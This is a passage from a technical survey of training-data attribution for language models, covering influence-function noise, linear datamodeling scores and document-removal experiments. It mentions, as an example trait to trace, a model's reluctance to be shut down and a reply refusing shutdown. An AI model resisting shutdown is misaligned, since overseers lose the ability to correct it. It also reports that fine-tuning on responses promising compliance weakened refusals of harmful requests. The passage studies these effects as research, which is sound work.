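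Measuring $\mu$ directly would require hundreds of training runs, so the f-INE algorithm estimates it from one. At intervals during training, it compares the query's gradient with the gradients of batches that include the example and of batches that don't. It then tries many thresholds for separating the two sets of results and keeps the largest $\mu$ it finds. Keeping the largest value biases each score slightly upward, which is a form of winner's curse. Variation within one run may also differ from variation between runs.

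f-INE's scores were nevertheless much steadier. In the test on planted instructions, which used an 8-billion-parameter language model, their relative variation over three runs was 64% lower than that of LESS, a version of TracIn for language models. f-INE also found more of the planted instructions. But when the researchers mislabelled 20% of a set of digits and used each method to find them, f-INE beat TracIn by only 0.05%, even though its scores were far more consistent.

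### Averaging over hundreds of models

Retraining hundreds of times for every document is impossible for a large corpus. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, avoided this by using the same models to estimate every document's effect. For each of three text collections, they trained 400 language models with about 112 million parameters, each on a random quarter of roughly two million documents. Any given document was in the training data of about 100 models and missing from the other 300. Its estimated effect is

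$$\text{average output with } d \;-\; \text{average output without } d$$

The luck of individual runs mostly cancels in these averages, as do the effects of the other documents, because chance decided which models received them. If a result varies between models with standard deviation $\sigma$, the noise in the estimate is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{100}+\tfrac{1}{300}} \approx 0.12\,\sigma$$

Comparing one model trained with the document and one trained without it would give noise of 1.41$\sigma$, about 12 times as much.

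Zhang and colleagues checked whether 400 models were enough by splitting them into separate groups and correlating the groups' rankings. The correlation was already levelling off near 1 with 96 models per group. A ranking from 192 models correlated at 0.992 or higher with the ranking from all 400, but this is an easier test because the 400 include those 192.

Those rankings concerned self-influence, the effect of a document on the model's ability to predict that same document. Self-influence is usually much larger than a document's effect on other text, and this makes it easier to rank. If true effects have variance $\tau^2$ and the noise from $m$ models has variance $v/m$, the expected correlation between two separate groups of $m$ models is

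$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + v/m}$$

Suppose groups of six models agree at 0.5 for self-influence, and that effects on other text have a tenth of the spread but the same noise. The correlations would then grow as follows:

| Models per group | Self-influence | Effects on other text |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 24 | 0.80 | 0.04 |
| 96 | 0.94 | 0.14 |
| 192 | 0.97 | 0.24 |

Training enough models to rank self-influence almost perfectly can therefore leave the ranking for an ordinary query mostly noise. The largest effects may still stand out, because the correlation is measured across all the documents.

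Zhang and colleagues found roughly this pattern in articles outside the training data. Single documents had almost no influence on a typical article, but a few articles were strongly influenced by one or several documents. One article was identical to a training document except for the start of its web address. Training on that document raised the share of the article's tokens that the models predicted correctly by 38 percentage points. The effect was 12 points for two versions of a news agency story about Pope Benedict XVI and 7 points for two reports of the same ice hockey game.

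The researchers saw no noticeable relationship between the documents when the score was below 2 points. Noise could easily produce scores of that size. If the models' accuracy on an article varied by 3 points, noise alone would bring the highest of two million estimates to about 1.7 points.

The larger effects are good evidence that influence really can be concentrated, at least when a model has memorised a text that closely resembles the query. These effects would probably be smaller in a modern language model, because Zhang and colleagues trained their models for 60 passes through the data, and the models began to overfit after about five.

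Training on random subsets also changes what the estimate means. Suppose a document has one exact copy in the corpus, and training on both has the same effect as training on one. Removing the document from the full corpus would then have no effect. But when each model trains on a random quarter of the corpus, about three quarters of the models don't see the copy, so the estimated effect is 75% of what it would be if the document were unique.

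In *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025) used even more models on a much smaller dataset. They fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter language model 1,000 times, each time on a random half of 1,500 question-and-answer records. Self-influence rankings again converged quickly, and by 500 models the remaining variation in the values was negligible.

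They then estimated the influence of every record on every other. For records without near-duplicates, the strongest influence was on average 9.1 times the second strongest. For records with four near-duplicates, the ratio was only 1.3, because similar records shared the influence. Selection among noisy scores can't explain the ratio of 9.1, because the second-strongest influence was itself the highest of about 1,500 noisy estimates. Selection therefore inflated it and made the ratio smaller.

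Meeus and colleagues studied text that was itself in the training data, so a dominant source is unsurprising. A newly written reply, such as the refusal to be shut down, has no such obvious source.

### This model or the training recipe?

Averaging away the differences between training runs, as assumed so far, is right only for some questions. Suppose a document raises an output's log-probability by 1 in half of all training runs and by 0 in the other half, because the model learns from it only if training happens to start in a certain way. An exact method would give it a score of 1 in some runs and 0 in others. The average, 0.5, is the right answer for someone who wants to know what the data tends to produce, but it is wrong for someone investigating one particular model, in which the document's effect is either 1 or 0.

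A developer who plans to remove documents and retrain needs to know their average influence across runs with the same data and procedure. An investigator who wants to know why a deployed model gave a harmful answer needs to know the documents' influence on that particular model. *f-INE* acknowledges that some applications need values for a specific run. The same document can have very different scores for two separately trained models, and each score can be correct for its own model.

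Mlodozeniec and colleagues treat the training recipe as a distribution of possible models and ask how removing an example would change that distribution. Removal might change the average output, the spread of outputs between runs, or both. In one of their examples, which fitted a curve to a few points, removing one point shifted the average prediction the most, while removing a neighbouring point shifted it only modestly but made the prediction vary far more between runs.

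They use the Wasserstein distance, which captures both kinds of change by measuring how far one distribution would have to move to become another. They ranked random groups of training examples in two small networks by this distance and by the change in the average. The two rankings shared 47% of their top tenth in one network and 54% in the other. Rankings by the change in the average and by the change in variance shared only 8% and 11%, about what chance would give. A list of top documents could therefore change substantially with the definition of influence, even if averaging had removed all the noise.

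Influence is harder to define exactly for one model. One could retrain the model without the document, keeping the same starting values and data order, but a small change early in training can grow until the retrained model differs from the original for reasons that have little to do with what the document says.

*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* takes a more local approach. The method makes many small random changes to the trained model and records the loss $\ell$ on both the document and the query. The score is the covariance of the two losses:

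$$\text{score}(d) = \operatorname{Cov}(\ell_d,\ \ell_{\text{query}})$$

The score is positive if changes to the model that make the document easier to predict also tend to make the query easier to predict. It describes the current model and does not account for how training produced it.

The random changes add noise of their own, but a researcher can reduce it by taking more samples, without training another model. One comparison in the paper used 2,000 samples. If they were independent, the correlation between two unrelated losses would have a standard error of about 0.022, and the highest of five million such correlations would be about 0.12. The samples come from gradual random walks, so they are not fully independent and the real noise would be larger. More sampling doesn't remove the bias that results if the random walk explores the nearby parameters poorly.

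### Why more prompts don't remove the noise

Researchers who study a trait, such as reluctance to be shut down, often average a document's influence scores over many prompts about that trait. This reduces the effect of each prompt's wording, but the scores all come from the same model. Averaging over similar prompts therefore doesn't remove any error that the luck of the model's training run put into the document's gradient, because the scores for those prompts share it.

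The noise in the score of document $d$ for prompt $q$ in run $r$ can be split into a shared part $a$ and a part $b$ that is specific to the prompt:

$$\text{score}_{d,q,r} = \text{average effect}_{d,q} + a_{d,r} + b_{d,q,r}$$

Averaging over $K$ prompts and $R$ runs leaves noise with variance

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(a)}{R} + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(b)}{KR}$$

The number of prompts appears only in the second term. If both parts have a standard deviation of 1, the noise in the average is:

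| Training runs | Prompts per run | Noise in the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| 1 | 100 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.32 |

Using 100 prompts on one model removes less than a third of the noise. Spreading the same number of scores over ten models removes about three quarters of it. However, training the extra models takes far more resources than writing extra prompts.

A researcher with only one run also cannot detect the shared part. If they estimated the uncertainty from the spread between 100 prompts, they would get a standard error of 0.1, when the real error is about 1. A document with no effect could easily score ten of these estimated standard errors above zero.

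Retraining has the same problem. If a model retrained without the top documents happens to come out more willing to be shut down, it will probably seem more willing on most of the prompts. That agreement across prompts would look like strong evidence that the documents mattered, even if another run on the same reduced data would have produced a less willing model. Zhang and colleagues also used the same 400 trained models for every query, so a document that happened to be in the training data of the better models would appear to help with many articles at once.

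## What does a good linear datamodeling score say about the top documents?

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) is the standard test of whether influence scores predict the results of retraining. A good LDS shows that the scores are fairly accurate on average across the whole corpus, but it is weak evidence about the few highest. A ranking could have an LDS of 0.95 even if all of its top ten documents were false positives.

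### From datamodels to the LDS

Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, introduced the LDS because they were dissatisfied with the existing checks. Judging the top examples by eye is subjective, and measuring leave-one-out effects takes too much computation. They proposed testing whether a method can predict what a model will do when it trains on only part of the data. For one query, the test has four steps:

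1. Draw random subsets of the training data, usually with half of the documents in each.
2. Add up the influence scores of the documents in each subset. The sum is the predicted output.
3. Train a new model on each subset and record its actual output for the query.
4. Rank the subsets by predicted output and again by actual output, and correlate the two rankings.

A result of 1 means the scores put the subsets in exactly the right order, and 0 means they were no help. Researchers average the result over many queries. In *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolling*, Bae, Lin and colleagues used 100 subsets and trained at least five models on each, so the test took at least 500 training runs per task.

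The idea came from datamodels, which Ilyas and colleagues introduced in 2022. To build a datamodel, researchers train models on many random subsets of the training data, then use linear regression to find the document scores whose sums best match the models' outputs. These scores naturally do well on the LDS, and Park and colleagues treat them as a kind of oracle, but finding them can take tens or even hundreds of thousands of trained models. The regression also includes a penalty that pushes many scores to exactly zero, so a short list of non-zero scores is partly a product of the penalty and is weak evidence that few documents matter.

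### Current values

Two 2026 papers report the LDS of several methods on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned it on Wikipedia text and compared the influence scores with 400 retrained models. *LoRIF* used a larger collection of Wikipedia articles and averaged five models for each of 100 training subsets.

| Method | *Bergson* | *LoRIF* |
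|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 0.983 | not tested |
| SOURCE | 0.387 | not tested |
| EK-FAC | 0.257 | 0.394 |
| LoRIF | not tested | 0.343 |
| LoGra | not tested | 0.312 |
| TrackStar | 0.184 | 0.262 |
| Plain product of gradients | not tested | 0.058 |
| Similarity of internal representations | not tested | 0.010 |

MAGIC works backwards through every step of a training run to calculate how each example affected the result. SOURCE approximates this by dividing the run into a few segments. The other methods need only the finished model, which is usually all that researchers have for a large language model. Of these methods, EK-FAC did best in both papers.

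The two columns aren't directly comparable, because the training set-ups differ and the LDS depends on how many models a researcher trains on each subset.

### Noise in the retrained models

Two models trained on the same subset give different outputs. Vary and colleagues measured how much this lowers the LDS for an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, the language model BERT trained on QNLI (deciding whether a sentence answers a question), and GPT-2 trained on WikiText-2 (Wikipedia articles). For the photographs, they trained 40 models on each of 300 random halves of the data. For each text dataset, they trained 20 models on each of 400 halves.

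They then compared two variances. The signal, $\sigma_F^2$, is how much the average output varies between subsets, and the noise, $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$, is how much the output varies between runs on the same subset. For the median query, the noise-to-signal ratio, $\lambda = \sigma_\varepsilon^2/\sigma_F^2$, was 3.43 on CIFAR-10, 0.19 on QNLI and 0.39 on WikiText-2. So on CIFAR-10, randomness between runs affected the output more than which half of the photographs the model was trained on.

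Averaging $R$ runs per subset reduces the noise variance to $\sigma_\varepsilon^2/R$. The remaining noise has nothing to do with the predictions, so it leaves their covariance with the outputs unchanged but makes the outputs more variable. This lowers the correlation to

$$\rho_R = \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation without retraining noise. With five runs on CIFAR-10, the denominator is $\sqrt{1 + 3.43/5} = 1.30$, so a researcher would measure about 77% of the noise-free correlation:

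| Runs per subset | CIFAR-10 | QNLI | WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 92% | 85% |
| 5 | 77% | 98% | 96% |
| 20 | 92% | over 99% | 99% |

Testing more subsets doesn't help, because the noise lowers the correlation by the same factor no matter how many you test. So a method with a five-run LDS of 0.40 on CIFAR-10 may be better than one with 0.45 on WikiText-2.

The formula applies to the ordinary correlation, but the LDS is a rank correlation. When two quantities follow a joint bell curve, a second formula converts one kind of correlation into the other. Vary and colleagues found this conversion accurate to within 0.006 in all 220 combinations of dataset, method and number of runs that they checked.

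The formula may also explain MAGIC's very high result. If the noise in *Bergson*'s runs was like that on WikiText-2, a method that predicted the average output perfectly would reach a correlation of only 0.85 with single runs. MAGIC's correlation was 0.979 before ranking. MAGIC follows one run, so it can also predict effects that depend on that run's data order, and the retrained models probably shared that order. Its score would then show that it can explain one training run, which is different from predicting what the data tends to produce.

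### Removing the noise

Vary and colleagues estimate the noise-free correlation from as few as two runs per subset. They calculate the variance between runs within each subset, average it over the subsets, and divide by the number of runs per subset. They then subtract the result from the variance of the subset averages to estimate the signal variance, and use that estimate to recalculate the correlation.

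Suppose the signal variance is 1 and the noise variance per run is 3.43, as on CIFAR-10. Averages of two runs then have a variance of 1 + 3.43/2 = 2.715, of which 1 is signal. The correction therefore multiplies the measured correlation by $\sqrt{2.715}$, or 1.65, which raises a measured 0.30 to 0.49.

The correction makes better use of the training runs than simple averaging. With a fixed number of runs, averaging more of them per subset reduces the noise but leaves fewer subsets. In the paper's analysis, halving the error takes about eight times as many runs with simple averaging and about four times as many with the correction. Reproducing a conventional five-run LDS with the correction took between a fifth and a half of the usual number of runs.

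They also corrected a smaller bias from using few subsets. If the true rank correlation is 0.5, the measured one averages about 0.46 on ten subsets and 0.495 on 100. With their correction, 32 subsets gave about the same accuracy on CIFAR-10 as 96 did without it.

The influence scores contain run noise too, and averaging them over several models raises the LDS. Let $c$ be the ratio of noise to signal in the predictions from one model's scores. From scores averaged over $K$ models, Vary and colleagues forecast the LDS for scores averaged over $E$ models:

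$$\rho_E = \rho_K\,\sqrt{\frac{1+c/K}{1+c/E}}$$

They estimate $c$ from how much the models' predictions differ. For example, if $c$ is 3 and scores averaged over two models have a correlation of 0.30, averaging over ten models should raise it to 0.42, and unlimited averaging would bring it close to 0.47. In most of their tests, forecasts from two models were within 0.008 of the measured values. TRAK on CIFAR-10 needed five models to reach similar accuracy because its scores were noisier.

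That limit helps in judging high influence scores because it separates run noise from systematic error. Once a researcher has removed the noise from both sides of the comparison, any remaining gap between the correlation and 1 comes from errors that averaging can't fix, including those from assuming that the effects of documents add up. Retraining can reveal these errors, which repeated scoring would miss.

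On WikiText-2, EK-FAC scores averaged over ten models reached a five-run LDS of 0.464. Removing the retraining noise raises this only to about 0.48, so the scores explain roughly a quarter of the differences between subsets. The rest comes from systematic error and any run noise left in the ten-model average.

### What the LDS measures about documents

If documents' effects add up, the LDS has a simple interpretation. Let $t_i$ be the true effect of document $i$ and $\hat t_i$ its influence score. Each document is in half of the subsets, so it contributes $t_i^2/4$ to the variance of the true outputs and $\hat t_i^2/4$ to the variance of the predictions. Without retraining noise, the correlation between predictions and outputs is

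$$\rho = \frac{\sum_i \hat t_i\, t_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i \hat t_i^2\;\sum_i t_i^2}}$$

with scores and effects both measured from their averages. This is just the correlation between scores and true effects across all the documents. The LDS, apart from its use of ranks, estimates that correlation without anyone having to measure the effects one by one.

The linear datamodeling score gives a rough idea of the average error in the influence scores. If the errors are independent of the true effects, the square of the correlation is the reliability. A correlation of 0.5 means a reliability of 0.25, so three quarters of the variance in the influence scores is error. This figure includes systematic error, which the variation between repeated scores does not capture.

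But the same average error can inflate the top scores by very different amounts. With a correlation of 0.5, the top scores in a long power-law tail could be almost uninflated if every score had an error of the same size. If gradient norms instead multiplied effects and errors alike, the highest scores would average four times the true effects.

### Ten false documents at the top

Suppose 10,000 documents have true effects that follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and a method gives each one a score equal to its true effect. The method also gives a score of 10 to ten other documents that have no effect. The largest of the 10,000 true effects would be about 3.9, so the ten documents with no effect would rank first.

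The squared true effects add up to about 10,000. The squared scores add up to 10,000 plus 10 × 10², or 11,000. The false documents add nothing to the numerator, so the correlation is

$$\frac{10{,}000}{\sqrt{11{,}000 \times 10{,}000}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1.1}} \approx 0.95$$

This LDS is far higher than any current method achieves when working from an already trained language model, but reading the top ten documents would reveal nothing true about the model.

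In a larger corpus, the correlation can stay high despite more false scores. Among five million documents with the same typical effect, 500 false scores of 20 would lower it only to 0.98. Studies of language models have fitted power laws to the top 500 documents, all of which would have false scores in this example.

### When the top dominates the LDS

Squaring gives large effects more weight, so the LDS can also depend almost entirely on a few documents. Suppose ten documents have real effects of about 300, and 10,000 others have typical effects of 1. A method scores the ten correctly but gives the others random scores of typical size 1. The ten contribute 900,000 to each sum of squares and the others contribute 10,000. The correlation is 900,000/910,000, or 0.99, even though the scores for 99.9% of the documents are random. If the method instead scored the 10,000 perfectly and gave the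 ten a score of zero, the correlation would be only 0.10.

LDS can also be low when most of the top ten documents have a real effect. In the earlier example, 1,000 documents had modest real effects and five million had none, and 98% of the ten highest scores belonged to documents with a real effect. The correlation would still be just 0.04, because noise in the millions of other scores would swamp the predictions.

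| Example | Correlation | Top ten |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 small effects scored perfectly, plus ten false scores of 10 | 0.95 | all false |
| Ten huge effects scored correctly, 10,000 small ones scored at random | 0.99 | all real |
| 1,000 modest effects among five million documents, with noise in every score | 0.04 | almost all real |

A researcher can partly tell these cases apart from the scores. Let $q$ be the share of the total squared scores held by a group of suspect documents. If none of these documents has real influence, the correlation can't exceed $\sqrt{1-q}$. A noise-free correlation above this limit would prove that at least some of them do have real influence, provided that the documents' effects are additive.

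This bound is useful only when a few scores are much larger than the rest. The log-normal distribution that matched the slopes Ruis and colleagues reported would put about 11% of the sum of the squared scores in the top 500 of five million documents. All 500 scores could then be false even if the correlation were as high as 0.94. With a correlation of 0.5, a researcher could rule out that a group's scores were all false only if the group held more than three quarters of the sum.

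The retrained models' outputs also give some evidence of how concentrated influence is, independent of the influence scores. If a single document dominated a query, the outputs would fall into two clusters, one from subsets with the document and one from subsets without it. Vary and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10 the outputs came closer to a bell curve as they averaged more runs, which suggests that no single photograph dominates the typical query. Less extreme concentration is harder to detect this way. If ten documents shared half of the variance equally, the outputs would have a kurtosis (a measure of how heavy the tails are) of 2.95, compared with 3 for a bell curve. On the two text datasets, the outputs still departed from a bell curve after averaging.

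### When effects don't add up

*Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out that very different relationships between data and output can have the same individual scores, and so the same summed predictions. Suppose two documents are copies, and a model gives an answer if it has seen either one. Or suppose they hold two halves of a proof, and the model gives the answer only if it has seen both. In both cases, adding either document makes the answer 50 percentage points more likely across random subsets, so the best additive score for each document is 0.5. The correlation between predictions and outputs is also the same, at 0.82.

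Removing one document from the full corpus would have no effect in the first case and would eliminate the answer in the second. Neither result matches the score of 0.5, even though no additive method could achieve a higher correlation. A method can therefore have a good LDS on random halves even when its scores are very different from the leave-one-out effects.

### Do better methods find better top documents?

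Two papers compared the LDS with a measure of the top documents. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs Through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (Heo, Rosser and Kim, 2026) tested 28 versions of influence scores on GPT-2, most of them using compressed gradients. Versions with a higher LDS tended to agree better with EK-FAC's top 20, with a rank correlation of 0.95. The correlation between the LDS and agreement with EK-FAC's whole ranking was lower, at 0.84.

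This supports using agreement with EK-FAC to compare compression methods, as Heo and colleagues do for models too large to retrain. But it isn't evidence that EK-FAC's top 20 documents are influential. If EK-FAC ranked an uninfluential document highly because of its long gradient, a compressed version would score better for ranking it highly too.

*LoRIF* used a version of Chang and colleagues' one-step training test, which doesn't rely on EK-FAC's ranking. Training on the top documents from methods with a higher LDS also raised the query's probability more, except for one method based on the similarity of internal representations. So a method that predicts retraining better probably finds more useful top documents on average. But the test trains on the top documents as a single batch, so a few good ones could produce the improvement while the rest did nothing. It also can't show whether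 the documents' scores were the right size.

Removing the top-ranked documents and retraining tests their influence more directly than the LDS does. Heo et al. and Bae et al. ran such tests and also measured the LDS.

### How many retrainings would detect one document?

The variances that Vary and colleagues measured also give a rough estimate of how many runs it would take to detect one document's effect. Suppose there are $n$ documents whose effects add up, with a typical (root-mean-square) effect of $t$. Each is in half of the random subsets, so together they give the outputs a variance of

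$$\sigma_F^2 = \frac{n\,t^2}{4}$$

Run noise has $\lambda$ times this variance. If a researcher trains $m$ models with one document and $m$ without it, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of $\sqrt{2\lambda\sigma_F^2/m}$. For the typical effect $t$ to equal two standard errors, the number of runs in each group must be

$$m = \frac{8\lambda\sigma_F^2}{t^2} = 2\lambda n$$

With 50,000 training images and CIFAR-10's ratio of 3.43, this is 343,000 runs with the image and as many without it. The number falls with the square of the effect, so an image with 100 times the typical effect needs only about 34 runs in each group:

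| Dataset | Training examples | Typical effect | 10 times typical | 100 times typical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 343,000 | 3,430 | 34 |
| QNLI | 50,000 | 19,000 | 190 | 2 |
| WikiText-2 | 4,656 | 3,600 | 36 | impossible |

The last entry is impossible because no document's effect can exceed $\sqrt{n}$ times the typical effect, or 68 times for WikiText-2. With 50,000 examples, at most five could have 100 times the typical effect on the same query, and five such examples would account for all of the signal variance.

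An effect of two standard errors passes the usual 5% significance test only about half the time, and detecting it 80% of the time would take about twice as many runs. The calculation assumes that a document has the same effect in the full corpus as in a random half, that run noise is equally large in both, and that the runs are independent.

In *LoRIF*'s leave-one-out test, runs with and without an example shared the same starting values, data order and batches, so part of the noise cancelled. LoRIF's scores had an average correlation of 0.40 with the measured effects, compared with 0.36 for LoGra. If the runs had been independent and as noisy as those on WikiText-2, even perfect scores would have had an average correlation of only about 0.58. But the test used 50 examples chosen at random from 1,024, so it provides little evidence about the highest scores.

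Using every run to study every document, as Zhang and colleagues did, is more efficient. With the 12,000 CIFAR-10 models that Vary and colleagues trained, an image with 100 times the typical effect would stand out by more than seven standard errors, while the highest of 50,000 estimates for images with no effect would be about 4.2 standard errors above zero. On WikiText-2, a passage with 20 times the typical effect would stand out by nearly six standard errors. Vary and colleagues have released their retraining results, which anyone could use to look for a heavy tail in the true effects.

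No such collection of retrained models exists for a language model's pretraining corpus. If five million documents had the same ratio of noise to signal as WikiText-2, detecting a typical document's effect would take 3.9 million runs in each group. Detecting an effect 100 times as large would take 390 runs in each group, and detecting one 1,000 times as large would take four.

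## Does changing the top-ranked documents change the model?

Detecting a single document's effect can take hundreds of training runs, so researchers usually change a group of top-ranked documents at once. They retrain the model without the group, retrain it without a random group of the same size, and compare the results. Removing the top-ranked group clearly hurt performance more in tests of predicting text, answering reading questions and recognising grammatical sentences. It made no consistent difference to how readily a model declines questions that have no known answer.

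| Model | What the test measured | Top-ranked documents removed | Share of training data | Effect compared with removing random documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | Predicting Wikipedia text | 50 to 300 | 1% to 6% | Perplexity 0.4 to 0.9 higher |
| Cohere model, 7 billion | Reading questions, free answers | 500 to 2,000 | 6% to 25% | Accuracy 10 to 19 points lower |
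| Cohere model, 7 billion | Reading questions, multiple choice | 1,000 to 2,500 | 10% to 25% | Accuracy 5 to 8 points lower |
| Five small models, 67 million each | 15 grammatical patterns | 60,000 | 2.5% | Accuracy 3 to 44 points lower |
| Four open models, 1 to 7 billion | Declining unanswerable questions | 1,600 | 2.5% | No consistent difference |

### Wikipedia passages and reading questions

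The first three rows come from Ruis and colleagues, who ran these tests to justify using EK-FAC. In the first test, they fine-tuned GPT-2 on WikiText-2, ranked the training passages by their influence on 50 other passages, and removed the highest-ranked ones. They then fine-tuned the original GPT-2 on the remaining passages five times, each time with a different data order. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. It is $e$ raised to the average negative log-probability per token.

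| Passages removed | Chosen at random | Chosen by plain product of gradients | Chosen by EK-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 22.09 | 22.16 | 22.49 |
| 100 | 22.12 | 22.22 | 22.66 |
| 200 | 22.20 | 22.35 | 22.88 |
| 300 | 22.15 | 22.45 | 23.05 |

Compared with random removal, removing EK-FAC's top 50 passages raised perplexity by 0.40, and removing its top 300 raised it by 0.90. On average, each of the top 50 therefore had about four times the effect of each of the next 250. The winner's curse can't have inflated this difference, because the perplexities came from new training runs and not from the scores used to pick the passages. This is good evidence that true effects, and not only scores, get larger towards the top of a ranking.

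The reading tests are noisier because each measured accuracy on only 50 questions. The 7-billion-parameter model got 51% of its free answers right after the top 500 of 8,000 examples were removed, compared with 61% after random removal, a difference of five questions. Removing the examples ranked highest by the plain product of gradients had nearly as large an effect, leaving accuracy at 55%. Ruis and colleagues suggest that curvature matters less when a model trains for only one pass through the data.

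Heo and colleagues also removed between 50 and 300 passages from GPT-2's fine-tuning data and averaged the results over five seeds. Their method compresses each gradient and keeps only one bit for each remaining number. Despite this compression, removing the passages it picked damaged the model more than removing those picked by rival compression methods, which also had a lower LDS.

### Learning grammar without the top-ranked sentences

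The largest of these experiments tested where small language models learn grammar. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained five models from different starting values on 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia. They tested the models on 15 grammatical patterns, using pairs of sentences such as "Only Bill would ever complain" and the ungrammatical "Even Bill would ever complain". A model is right when it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

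For each pattern, they ranked all training sentences by EK-FAC score, corrected for gradient norm. They set aside the sentences that displayed the pattern directly and removed the 60,000 highest-scoring of the others. The control was a random group matched for sentence length and word frequency. To limit noise between runs, each retrained model kept the original's starting values and data order. They trained 270 models for these tests, including other controls.

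Removing the top-ranked sentences hurt accuracy more than removing the matched group in all 75 combinations of pattern and model, by a median of about 12 percentage points. Removing 60,000 sentences that shared words with the test pairs usually had little effect, so a simple keyword match can't explain the result. Removing one pattern's top-ranked sentences lowered accuracy on that pattern by a median of 11.4 points but on the other patterns by only 0.3, so these sentences weren't just good training text in general.

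The sizes of the drops are harder to interpret. On five patterns, accuracy ended below the 50% expected from guessing. On one of them it fell from 55% to 6%, so the retrained models nearly always preferred the ungrammatical sentence, instead of merely lacking a preference for the grammatical one. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that, for poorly learned patterns, removing documents may only shift preferences about the particular sentence templates in the test.

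They also found that removal reduced accuracy most on the patterns where the original models were least accurate, and took this to mean that those patterns depend on a small set of sentences or on fragile surface regularities. But accuracy would fall most on those patterns even if every pattern had equally broad support. Suppose the models' preferences across test pairs follow a bell curve, and removal shifts them all half a standard deviation toward the wrong answer. A pattern that starts at 55% correct falls to about 35%, while one that starts at 96% falls only to about 89%.

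Two patterns were also tested with only the top 20,000 sentences removed, which gives a better measure of concentration. The test measured extra loss on the test pairs, which reflects how strongly the model prefers one sentence as well as which one it prefers. Removing the top 20,000 caused 60% as much extra loss as removing the top 60,000 on one pattern, and 40% as much on the other. An even spread would give 33%, so the effects were only mildly concentrated within the top 60,000.

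The experiment also left many of the highest-scoring sentences in place because they displayed the pattern directly. For sentences like "There aren't many lights darkening", such examples made up 90% of the top 100. The experiment therefore shows that high-scoring sentences matter, but it doesn't test the very top of the ranking.

### Teaching a model to say it doesn't know

*From Reweighting to Rewriting* describes tests of a disposition, which is closer to what a developer might want to trace. The researchers fine-tuned four open models on 64,000 instruction-response examples. They scored each example for its influence on short refusals to 300 questions, most of which had no known answer or rested on a false premise. They then selected the 1,600 highest-scoring examples, which should encourage such refusals, and the 1,600 lowest-scoring, which should discourage them.

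Deleting the top examples should make a model decline fewer unanswerable questions, and deleting the bottom ones should make it decline more. Doubling either group's weight should have the opposite effect. The measured effects were weak and unstable, and some were the opposite of what was expected. Neither using other weights nor changing 800 or 3,200 examples produced a steady trend.

The same examples had much larger effects when the researchers kept each instruction but replaced its response. To encourage refusals, they used one of 80 stock sentences saying that the model could not answer. These are the shares of unanswerable questions that each model then declined:

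| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | Top-ranked examples rewritten | Bottom-ranked examples rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35% | 39% | 43% | 49% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 48% | 48% | 56% | 63% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42% | 47% | 63% | 49% |
| OLMo2-7B | 47% | 50% | 60% | 63% |

Rewriting responses so that they promised compliance moved the models in the opposite direction, again by more than rewriting random examples did. Rewriting more examples strengthened the effect.

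Refusals of harmful requests in OLMo2-7B showed a similar contrast. On one safety test, the model scored 0.841 with the original data. Deleting either the top-ranked or the bottom-ranked examples gave 0.825, though the two deletions should have had opposite effects. Deleting random examples gave 0.806. Replacing the responses in random examples with promises to comply lowered the score to 0.631, and doing the same to the top-ranked examples lowered it to 0.416.

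### What rewriting tests

The ranking clearly carried information about which examples were relevant, since both ends had a far higher share of material about unanswerable questions than the training set as a whole. One top-ranked example was a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, with a response that declined to give one. A bottom-ranked example was a question about whether two pieces of music were similar "or not something you know", with a confident answer.

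Noise from individual training runs can't explain most of these results. The two OLMo2 models shared 41.5% of their top 1,600 examples and 49.5% of their bottom 1,600, compared with 2.5% expected by chance. The smallest model's ranking was also better than random selection at choosing examples to rewrite for the other three models. Large gradients don't explain the results either, because on OLMo2-1B the influence ranking had larger and more lasting effects than ranking by gradient norm.

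The sign of the scores was less reliable. Between 12% and 15% of Gemma's bottom-ranked examples were among the other models' top-ranked ones, several times the share expected by chance. On OLMo2-1B, choosing examples by the size of their scores, ignoring sign, worked about as well for encouraging refusals as choosing by signed score. The size of a score seems to have indicated that an example concerned the behaviour, but its sign was a poor guide to the effect of deleting the example.

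It is tempting to conclude that the deletions failed because the scores were wrong, since the rewrites show that the examples mattered. But rewriting is a bigger intervention, even according to the influence formula. For an effect small enough to be linear, deletion and rewriting should change the output by

$$\Delta_{\text{delete}} = -\,\text{score}(\text{old}), \qquad \Delta_{\text{rewrite}} = \text{score}(\text{new}) - \text{score}(\text{old})$$

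If an example's score is 1 with its old response and 10 with its new one, deleting it changes the output by −1 and rewriting it changes the output by +9. The researchers recalculated the scores with the new responses and found a large upward shift, especially for the bottom-ranked examples. So the scores could be accurate even if deletion has a weak effect and rewriting has a strong one. The stronger evidence against the scores is that deleting or doubling examples often changed the output in the wrong direction.

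Rewriting also can't show where the original tendency came from. A question about Alice's social security number is a good example for teaching a model to decline, whether or not the model originally learned to decline from it.

### Documents that stand in for one another

Removing documents may not change a model because others teach the same thing. Sindlinger and colleagues started with sentences known to carry a fact or grammatical pattern, removed them, and then checked whether influence scores would find them. For each fact their Wikipedia-trained model had learned, they removed every sentence they could identify as naming both entities in the fact, such as Warsaw and Poland. If either entity was fairly rare, they also removed the sentences that mentioned it without the other.

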